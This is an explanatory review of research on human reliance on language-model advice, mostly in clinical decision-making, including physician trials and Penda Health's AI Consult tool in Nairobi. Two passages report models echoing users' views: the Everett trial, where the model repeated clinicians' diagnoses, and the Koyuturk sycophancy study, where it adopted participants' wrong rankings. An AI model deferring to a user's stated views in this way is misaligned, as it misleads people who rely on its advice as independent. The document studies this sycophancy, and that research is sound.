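A larger panel does not necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one. Checking the models for contradictions would not help with the worst cases either. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), a shared error that is also internally consistent produces no contradictions.

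Errors were easier for the traffic light to flag in this trial than they would be in a clinic. One of its three raters was GPT-5.1, the same model that gave the advice, but the researchers had inserted the errors. Although a model has a fair chance of flagging a recommendation that someone has altered, it will often repeat its own mistake when asked to rate it. The trial shows that physicians can benefit from a warning when the panel is able to give one, but it provides much less evidence of how often the panel could do so in a clinic.

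The evidence from multiple-choice tests isn't decisive, because judging a written recommendation is a different task from answering a question, and a model may spot a flaw in an argument even if it would have reached the same conclusion itself. Researchers could easily check this before involving any physicians by collecting cases that GPT-5.1 got wrong unaided, running the panel on them and counting the colours.

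How an undeserved green light would affect physicians is also unknown, but the dermatology study suggests that a cue that reassures people about correct advice can easily reassure them about wrong advice too. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether the sources shown with each answer supported it. When the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which sources seemed convincing.

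### Physicians who scored below the model they could consult

The Pakistani trials tested for over-reliance on AI. The best-known evidence of under-reliance comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), whose rubric the first Pakistani trial largely reused. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal references, and half had only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

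The trial did not test why physicians scored lower than the model. Many people concluded that physicians had ignored better answers from the model, and some probably did, but there are at least two other explanations. First, the researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, whereas 29 of the 50 physicians used language models less than once a month or had never used one. A physician who asks a narrow question never receives the kind of answer that scored 92%, and so cannot reject it. Second, the rubric rewards writing down many findings for and against each diagnosis, which a model does in seconds and a physician with ten minutes per case may not bother to do. The 92% is also based on only 18 answers, three for each vignette.

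GPT-4 is now an old model, and later trials have mostly found that physicians benefit from access to a language model. The figures below are not all comparable, because the first row gives medians and the Pakistani trial may have used different cases.

| Trial | Physicians without a model | Physicians with a model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, United States | 74% | 76% | 92% |
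| Earlier trial in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above physicians with a model |
| Everett and colleagues, United States | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |

The last of these, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), is the most direct successor. It used the same vignettes and scoring as Goh and colleagues, but gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with them in a fixed sequence. The clinician and the model each analysed the case, then the model set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised both analyses. Clinicians averaged 85% when the model went first and 82% when they did, and neither group was clearly worse than the model alone. GPT-4 alone did about as well as in the earlier trial, so the researchers credit the workflow. That is reasonable, but the trial did not compare the workflow with ordinary ChatGPT.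 The baseline of 75% also appears to come from the first answers of the clinicians who went first, so part of their gain may come from having a second look.

This trial also measured some of the harm. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's view and fell in 12. The model's view was also less independent than it looked. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had been given them first, and 3% when it had not. A second opinion from a model that has already been given the first is less useful than it seems, because the clinician may mistake repetition of their own diagnoses for independent confirmation.

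Other results suggest that the benefit depends on the work. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a second trial by Goh's team, from 2025, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. It also cites reviews in which clinicians with a model did better on average, though the effects varied widely and there was a substantial risk that disappointing studies went unpublished. In the Spanish simulation, doctors gained most from the assistant in the hardest quarter of cases (44 percentage points) and did about eight points worse with it in the easiest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they estimated each case's difficulty from the same doctors' results.

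In both American trials the model alone scored highest. Physicians may add very little on a written vignette, because someone has already examined the patient, decided which facts matter and typed them up. DHInsights' *AI vs. physicians* (2026) reports on a newer study in *Science*, in which a language model outperformed physicians on several clinical tasks. Peter Brodeur, one of the study's researchers, said they were "in no way" claiming that AI was ready to replace physicians, and they called for trials in real care.

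### Whether training makes a difference

Most guidelines, including those of Yurrita and colleagues and the Pentagon's memo, recommend training as the remedy. The Pakistani trials cannot show whether it works, because every participant had been trained. The first trial does show that after 20 hours of training, including practice in evaluating output, physicians could still be misled by errors that their teachers thought they should be able to find. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse.

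A comparison across countries is weak evidence that training helps physicians use a model. Access to a model raised scores by 27.5 points, after adjustment, among trained physicians in Pakistan and by two points among mostly untrained ones in the United States. But the Pakistani physicians had much more room to improve, since they started from 42.6% and the Americans from 74%. The Pakistani physicians without a model had also taken the training, so the 27.5 points measure the effect of the model rather than the training.

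A proper test of whether training reduces the damage from flawed advice would train half the physicians and give flawed advice to half of each group. The trial would have to be large. If it repeated the first Pakistani trial and added a second group of 44 untrained physicians, its estimate of the effect of training would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. It could easily miss the effect even if training halved the damage from 14 points to seven.

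Studies with weaker designs have given mixed results. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, general practitioners and internists scored higher on clinical scenarios after a course and with AI than they had before. The study used volunteers and a before-and-after design, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the course and how much from the AI. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy intervention improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It cites a 2025 study in which a short intervention did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

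Training may improve the advice people receive more than their ability to judge it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied people who did a ranking task in conversation with a model. Participants' mistakes tended to carry over into the model's answers, which made both its feedback and their final rankings worse. After participants were taught about AI and prompting, the model repeated their wrong rankings less often, but their errors still affected its advice. A physician who has learned to write good prompts could have the same problem after mentioning a suspected diagnosis in one.

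## Laboratory experiments on when people accept a model's advice

A 20-hour course like the one in Pakistan is a lot to require of every user, and much common guidance is simpler. It advises people to decide before they see the model's answer, or to treat that answer as a second opinion, and it assumes that they will learn a tool's limits by seeing it fail. Three 2026 studies examine these ideas with trainee teachers and people recruited online. Their settings are less realistic than a trial with physicians but easier to control.

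### Why teams often do worse than their better member

In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, which helps explain why people want such guidance. According to MIT Sloan, the combinations often fell short on decisions but showed more promise on creative tasks.

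This is a strict comparison. In the Pakistani team's earlier trial, for example, access to a model raised physicians' scores by 27.5 points, but they still scored lower than the model alone. An employer whose only alternative is the unaided person would still value that improvement. The average also covers many tasks and systems, so it is a poor predictor of how any particular team will perform.

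In the later study *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, the players on a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two agents, and then gave a final answer. The teams did better than either people or AI alone, and in 5.5% of cases they reached a right answer that neither the players nor the agents had given at first. The question writers had tried to make each side's strengths cover the other's weaknesses, so the tournaments show that such gains are possible, but not how common they are in ordinary work.

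### What cognitive forcing gains and costs

The trivia players answered first so that the researchers could measure the agents' effect. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had tested the same step as a remedy for over-reliance. They borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a clinician's quick first impression. They suspected that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead form a general view of how competent the AI is, so an explanation may just make the AI look more competent.

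In one experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

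| Share who chose the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on the meals the AI got wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that making people decide first works better than making them wait.

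Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was right on nine of every 12 scored meals. The averages in the table imply that people got about 72% of those nine right with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. This five-point drop is inferred from rounded figures and could easily be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about one time in five.

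Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A designer who picked the version with the best user ratings could therefore pick the one that protects people least. Waiting 30 seconds per decision would also add 50 minutes to the day of someone who handles 100 cases.

The benefit was also uneven, though the evidence for this comes mainly from the harder version of the task, which required people to get both the ingredient and its replacement right. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who did so from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work, and from 3% to 6% among the others, an increase that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient alone.

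### Deciding before looking at the advice

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the effect of deciding before seeing AI advice on a task closer to professional work. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge first, to see the AI's advice first, or to work without AI. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, participants chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer was correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's.

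GPT-4 drafted the advice and Yan revised it. Half of the recommendations each person saw were sound, and the other half contained a teaching error but were written just as professionally. In one scenario, a student rarely speaks in class but takes notes and completes the work. The misleading advice described the student as not engaged and recommended calling on students at random.

People who saw the advice first could also reread the scenario and change their answer. After Yan excluded participants who failed an attention check or finished implausibly fast, the main comparison was between 72 people who judged first and 76 who saw the advice first.

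| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice: right answer | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading advice: copied it completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Good advice: right answer | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, people who judged first were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who did not, or 1.43 times as often. Their odds of a right answer were 1.91 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). The result held up when Yan put the excluded participants back in, with an odds ratio of 1.81.

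When the advice was misleading, people who saw it before making their own judgement did worse than the group without AI, while those who recorded a judgement first did about as well. Recording a judgement first seems to have kept misleading advice from making people's performance worse. The comparison is inexact because the group without AI followed a slightly different procedure.

When the advice was good, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, but Yan did not design the trial to show that they are equivalent. The odds ratio of 0.82 (0.60 to 1.13) is compatible with anything from a loss of roughly ten percentage points to a gain of about three. With half of the advice wrong, judging first raised average accuracy by 7.6 points. If only one recommendation in 20 were wrong, the estimated loss under good advice would almost exactly cancel the gain under wrong advice.

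People who judged first also made limited use of good advice. When the advice was sound, they corrected a wrong first answer in 19.5% of cases and still ended with a wrong answer in 34.8%. They therefore took good advice in only about 36% of the cases where they needed it, assuming none of them abandoned a right answer that the advice supported. Judging first was probably not the main reason, because the group that saw the advice first ended up wrong about as often.

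Yan did not register the analysis plan in advance, and the same experts approved both the answer key and the classification of the advice. The trial also cannot show why judging first helped. People may have read the scenario more carefully, noticed conflicts with the advice, or stuck to what they had written. A test without AI two weeks later was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether judging first also helps trainees learn.

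### Counting the same evidence twice

A person who makes a judgment and then finds that the model agrees may become much more confident. Whether the added confidence is justified depends on how much of the model's evidence is new to the person.

Suppose a physician thinks a patient is as likely as not to have an infection, so the odds are 1 to 1. A blood test then gives a result that is four times as common in patients with the infection as in those without it. Multiplying the odds by this factor, called the likelihood ratio, gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. The physician then uses a model, which predicts from the same blood test result that an infection is likely. If the physician treats this prediction as independent evidence of equal strength, the odds become 16 to 1, or about 94%. The probability should stay at 80%, because the prediction adds no new information about the patient.

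If the model had instead relied on a scan the physician had not seen, and that scan had the same likelihood ratio and independent errors, 94% would have been correct. The model's answer could have the same wording in both cases.

Counting evidence twice can also reverse a decision. Suppose the physician's own examination gives odds of 6 to 1 against infection. Adding the blood test changes the odds to 4 to 6 in favor of infection, a probability of 40%. If the physician counts the test twice, the odds become 16 to 6 in favor, or about 73%.

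Researchers call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people made it when combining several sources, and a study in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses in some circumstances. A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy said that people fail to account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's.

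### How much harm double-counting could do

In November 2026 the same group, most of them at MIT, published a fuller model with data. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, treat each side's evidence as a set of cues, such as a test result or a familiar pattern. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap completely decides according to this sum:

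Combined evidence = person's evidence + β × AI's evidence

Each term is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so adding the terms is the same as multiplying the ratios. The person says yes if the sum is positive. Trust, β, is 1 if the person gives the AI's evidence full weight, and lower if they discount it. An ideal decision-maker would also adjust both weights for the overlap.

If each side's capability is the total information in its cues, the AI makes such a person less accurate when:

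AI's capability ÷ person's capability < (β + 2λ − 2) ÷ β

With full trust and 90% overlap, the right-hand side is 0.8, so an AI less than 80% as capable as the person would do harm. It would add too little new evidence to make up for the double-counting.

The formulas also show how large the harm would be. In one example, a person has ten equally informative cues and is right 76% of the time, while an AI has five such cues and is right 69% of the time.

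| AI's five cues | Person ignores overlap | Person allows for overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All new to the person | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| All known to the person | 74.9% | 76.0% |

In this example, double-counting lowers accuracy by only about one point. The larger difference, almost five points, arises because the AI adds no new information, which even an ideal decision-maker could not avoid. If the person gave the AI only a quarter of full weight, accuracy would be 75.9%, so some distrust can protect people who ignore overlap. The same distrust would waste useful evidence if the cues were new.

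WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a copy of MIT's announcement, overstates this result by saying that with strong neglect and a lot of overlap, the team will do worse than either member alone. In the paper's main model, a team that ignores the overlap can do worse than the person or worse than the AI, but never worse than both. In the example above, the team's 74.9% is between the AI's 69% and the person's 76%.

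### What the data show about overlap and trust

Kong and colleagues reanalysed ChatBench, a 2025 study in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. The reanalysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

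Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with a model's help. Workers using GPT-4o reached 85.1%, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Workers using Llama reached 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results fit the meta-analysis, in which people gained a lot from a strong model but still did worse than the model alone.

Kong and colleagues did not observe harm from double-counting, and their data give little support to the idea that it hurt these workers. They rejected the hypothesis that workers ignored overlap completely, but could not determine how well workers allowed for it. One method put workers' awareness of overlap at 0.315 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another put it at 1. The main estimates of overlap were low, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, though a second method gave 48% and 37%. Workers gave the AI's evidence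 only about 28% of full weight, and at that level of trust the theory predicts harm only when overlap exceeds about 86%, which is higher than any of these estimates.

The 28% may also exaggerate how much workers distrusted the model. The researchers measured the strength of the model's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly in up to 50 attempts. Some of the workers' caution was probably reasonable, because they saw only one response and could not know that the model had answered one question correctly in all 50 attempts and another in only 30.

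A simulation by Kong and colleagues suggests that more trust in the AI would help only with the stronger model, GPT-4o. When a worker and the AI disagreed, a rule chose the answer more likely to be correct, based on the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, while workers did so in 70%, and it raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Workers could read Llama's reasoning, which the rule did not use, and this probably helped them reject some of its mistakes.

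### What recording a judgement first can do about shared evidence

If a person records a judgement before seeing the model's advice, the advice cannot have influenced that judgement, so any agreement is not due to the person copying the model. The model's input should also exclude the person's judgement, because the model may repeat it, as it did with clinicians' diagnoses in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

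But a person and a model can still read the same misleading document, just as two people who have not spoken to each other can. The physician in the earlier example could record 80% before consulting the model and still move to 94% afterwards. Recording the judgement might even make this more likely, because the model would then appear to confirm a view the physician had already committed to.

The trivia tournaments offer some evidence of this danger. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of its two AI agents agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. The teams may still have been acting rationally, since the wrong answer had two votes to one and they could not tell which votes rested on the same mistake. When people and AI disagreed, choosing by the agents' stated confidence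 did little better than chance.

Yan's trial supports the same conclusion. People who answered before seeing the advice went on to copy the misleading answer completely in 25.8% of cases, but they abandoned a correct first answer in only 10.3%. In at least 15.5% of cases, then, they copied the misleading answer after a first answer that was already wrong, and the advice may have confirmed some of their mistakes.

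No experiment here measures double-counting both in people who judge first and in people who see the advice first. All the ChatBench workers in the reanalysis answered first, as did the trivia teams on these questions. It is therefore unknown how judging first affects correlation neglect, if at all.

A more promising step is for the physician to record the evidence as well as the judgement, for example "80%, because of the blood test", and then ask what the model relied on. If it cites only the same test, its agreement should not raise the estimate. If it cites an old letter that the physician missed, the physician can read the letter and judge how much it adds. Comparing sources can show that both relied on the same document, but it would not reveal that both had learned the same outdated rule. The model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its answer.

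Organisations could reduce overlap instead of relying on users to notice it. Kong and colleagues recommend training models to supply what people miss. An organisation that cannot train its own model could have an existing one search for evidence against the person's view or read documents the person has not read.

### Whether seeing errors makes people better judges of a tool

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond after seeing a generative tool fail. AI systems sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard. The researchers expected errors on easy tasks to discourage people from using the tool more than errors on hard tasks would.

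In one experiment, 577 American adults saw a tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. For each diagram, the software drew a random price, and participants paid that price and used the tool only if they had bid at least as much. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone indifferent to risk who expects the tool to succeed 60% of the time should bid $0.30.

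| Failures seen in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Average bid | Success rate the bid implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| Three | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| Five | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

People were clearly less willing to use the tool when it made more errors. The difficulty of the failed tasks made no significant difference, with average bids of $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones. In a questionnaire, however, easy failures lowered people's general expectations of AI more than hard ones did, which is another example of attitudes and behaviour that did not match. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones.

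These results do not show that seeing errors made people better calibrated. After one error, the success rate implied by participants' bids was far below the rate they had seen. After five, it was closer, because the rate they saw had fallen by 40 points and the implied rate by only 12. But the low bids may partly reflect caution, since cautious people bid less than a chance is worth on average, or doubt about their own skill, since participants had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams.

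An average bid could also hide good calibration. Someone who had seen the tool fail only on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, which might leave their average unchanged. To measure calibration, Anthis and colleagues would have to compare people's expectations for each kind of diagram with how often the tool succeeded. For decision support, it matters most whether seeing failures helps people recognise the next one, and bids made before the tool produces anything cannot measure that.

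The trivia tournaments tested something closer to this, because players saw over many rounds which of the AI's answers were right. Teams could mute an agent to stop it from answering certain questions by itself, and its recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether they did. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than they would have with perfect foresight, often after the agent had already lost the team points. These were experienced players who learned within moments whether an answer was right, whereas a physician may not find out for weeks, or ever, that a model's advice was wrong.

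## A decision aid in Nairobi clinics

AI Consult is a language-model tool that checks clinicians' notes during real visits at Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician decides how to respond. In a 2025 study, physicians who read the records found fewer errors when clinicians had the tool. A randomised trial published in June 2026 also found better records but could not show that patients did better.

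Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, work under supervision for a fourth, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Penda built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Why Penda replaced a button with automatic checks

In the first version of the decision aid, from February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to ask for advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but that clinicians tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar. A clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to click, so the researchers recommended looking for alternatives to a tool that clinicians have to ask for advice.

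In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of these visits (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared at least partly in the final record. The researchers calculated that clinicians acted on only 22% of beneficial advice.

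Clinicians therefore seem to have followed bad advice much more readily than good. But when the researchers audited the cases of most concern, most were omissions by the model, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then changed nothing would appear to have adopted harmful advice. The 58% figure probably overstates how often the model's advice led to new mistakes, though the advice may well have reassured some clinicians about mistakes they had already made.

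### One visit, step by step

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version Penda introduced in January 2025. Whenever a clinician fills in an important field (the patient's complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model also receives a summary of relevant clinical guidelines. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

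| Signal | Meaning | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green tick | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow bell | Moderate concern | Nothing, but can open the advice |
| Red pop-up | Safety-critical concern | Acknowledge it before continuing |

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. A yellow signal then appeared, with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day.

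Later in a visit like this, the tool would also check any tests, the diagnosis and the prescription. If the clinician prescribed an antibiotic for an ordinary cold, a red pop-up might flag it as unnecessary. She would have to acknowledge the pop-up but could keep the prescription. If she deleted the prescription, the model would check the new entry, and the signal would probably turn yellow or green. If she kept it, the visit would probably end with the red alert still active, which Penda calls "left in red".

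Penda adjusted the tool to prevent alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore alerts because they see so many. In one early design, when a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the tool checked the notes they were still writing, which could produce another red alert. Penda also made the tool more lenient about incomplete patient histories, though missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. Checking only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

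Red alerts were still common. Among clinicians with the tool, the first check of at least one part of the record came back red in about 45% of visits at the start of the study and about 35% at the end. At those rates, a clinician who saw 20 patients a day would have had a pop-up in at least seven to nine visits. Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without.

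### What the 2025 study found

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups, of 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. They do not explain the difference of 270 visits, less than 1% of the total.

The error rates come from a random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool or that the study was about one. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover visits from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates below are calculated from the reported relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

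| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The well-known figures of 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors are therefore correct, but they are relative reductions. The panel judged that about half of the visits with the tool still had a treatment error.

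When two physicians on the panel rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance, at 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters did not know which group a visit belonged to, so their inconsistency is more likely to have hidden part of the tool's effect than to have created a false one.

A bigger problem is that the raters saw only what clinicians had written. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and by the end of the study those who had it wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. If two clinicians asked a patient the same questions and only one wrote down the answers, the other would get a worse score for history. This may explain why history scores improved most. Fuller notes could also have raised treatment scores, because these covered advice to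 the patient and follow-up plans. But clinicians with the tool also prescribed the wrong medicines less often, which is hard to explain by fuller notes alone.

OpenAI's role in the study is another reason for caution, because the company paid for it, selected the physician raters, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Random assignment and blinded raters limit how much this could have affected the results. The researchers also had two OpenAI models rate the visits, and those ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors, of 22% and 19%. But clinicians with the tool had often revised their notes until another OpenAI model no longer flagged problems, so the agreement among the models adds little evidence. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the models' estimates.

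### How coaching changed the response to red alerts

For clinicians without the tool, the software ran the same checks but hid the results, which let Penda see how often their visits would have ended in red. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found that most were good.

In March, Penda began to coach clinicians. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits, and managers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. Penda told clinicians how often their visits ended in red and how they ranked among their peers, and praised those who did well. It also asked them to type their notes during the visit, because an alert about a medicine is of little use once the patient has collected the medicine.

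The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% in this period. In the first month it was 4%, which could easily have been due to chance. Coaching probably helped, but Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable, and the study cannot separate these effects.

One death in the first month shows why the display matters. An infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not determine whether the clinician saw the alerts, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably.

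The left-in-red rate has a weakness as a target because it measures whether clinicians clear the tool's red ratings, which is only part of appropriate reliance. The panel found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis ended in red, so it considered more than half of those diagnoses acceptable. A clinician who rightly keeps a diagnosis that the tool rates red gets a worse score than one who wrongly gives it up. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything.

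Korom and colleagues also see the fall in first red alerts, from 45% to 35%, as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may instead have learned what to write to avoid a red alert. Testing them without the tool would help show which they learned.

### What happened to patients

In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said in a call eight days later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers for fewer than 40% of visits. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Of those who had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones.

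In March 2026 the Kenyan surgeon Nicholas Okumu warned against "premature celebration" of the study, in Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. The randomised trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, came out three months later. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

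The main outcome was treatment failure, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

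A report by the US public radio network NPR, on Michigan Public's site, described this as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. A reader could easily miss that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment is sensible because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. Still, a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of benefit. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

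Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 2,000 records and gave better ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. Yet the trial found no clear improvement in several practices, including antibiotic prescribing for fever and the diagnosis of high blood pressure. The tool may have improved the records more than the care, but some of these comparisons involved few patients.

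The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the control group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. Anything they had learned from it would have reduced the difference between the two groups.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23% (232 cases). The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases, so in at least 484 of those they had followed some or all of the advice. Since so few alerts were unsafe, the main problem was under-reliance, and much of it involved following only part of good advice.

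### Whether a green tick could cause omission errors

AI Consult shows a green tick when it finds nothing wrong, although OpenAI describes it as a safety net that "activates only when there might be an error". Penda added the tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming. The tick saves time, but a busy clinician could easily read it as approval. The table shows how often the panel in the 2025 study found an error in a part of the record, grouped by the last colour the tool gave that part.

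| Part of the visit | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Tests | 31% | 33% | 29% |
| Diagnosis | 21% | 35% | 46% |
| Treatment | 34% | 54% | 68% |

The colours were informative except for tests, where green meant almost nothing. The panel still found errors in about one in five diagnoses and one in three treatments that had a green signal. The tool uses only what the clinician has typed, so it cannot detect a symptom that nobody asked about.

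These figures show that the tool misses errors, but not whether the tick makes clinicians less careful, because the figures appear to include visits where the signal was hidden. Korom and colleagues describe three safety reports in which the tool failed to suggest a safer course, including one about a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. They conclude that the tool did not change what happened in these visits. That may be right, but nobody knows whether the clinician would have looked again without the tool.

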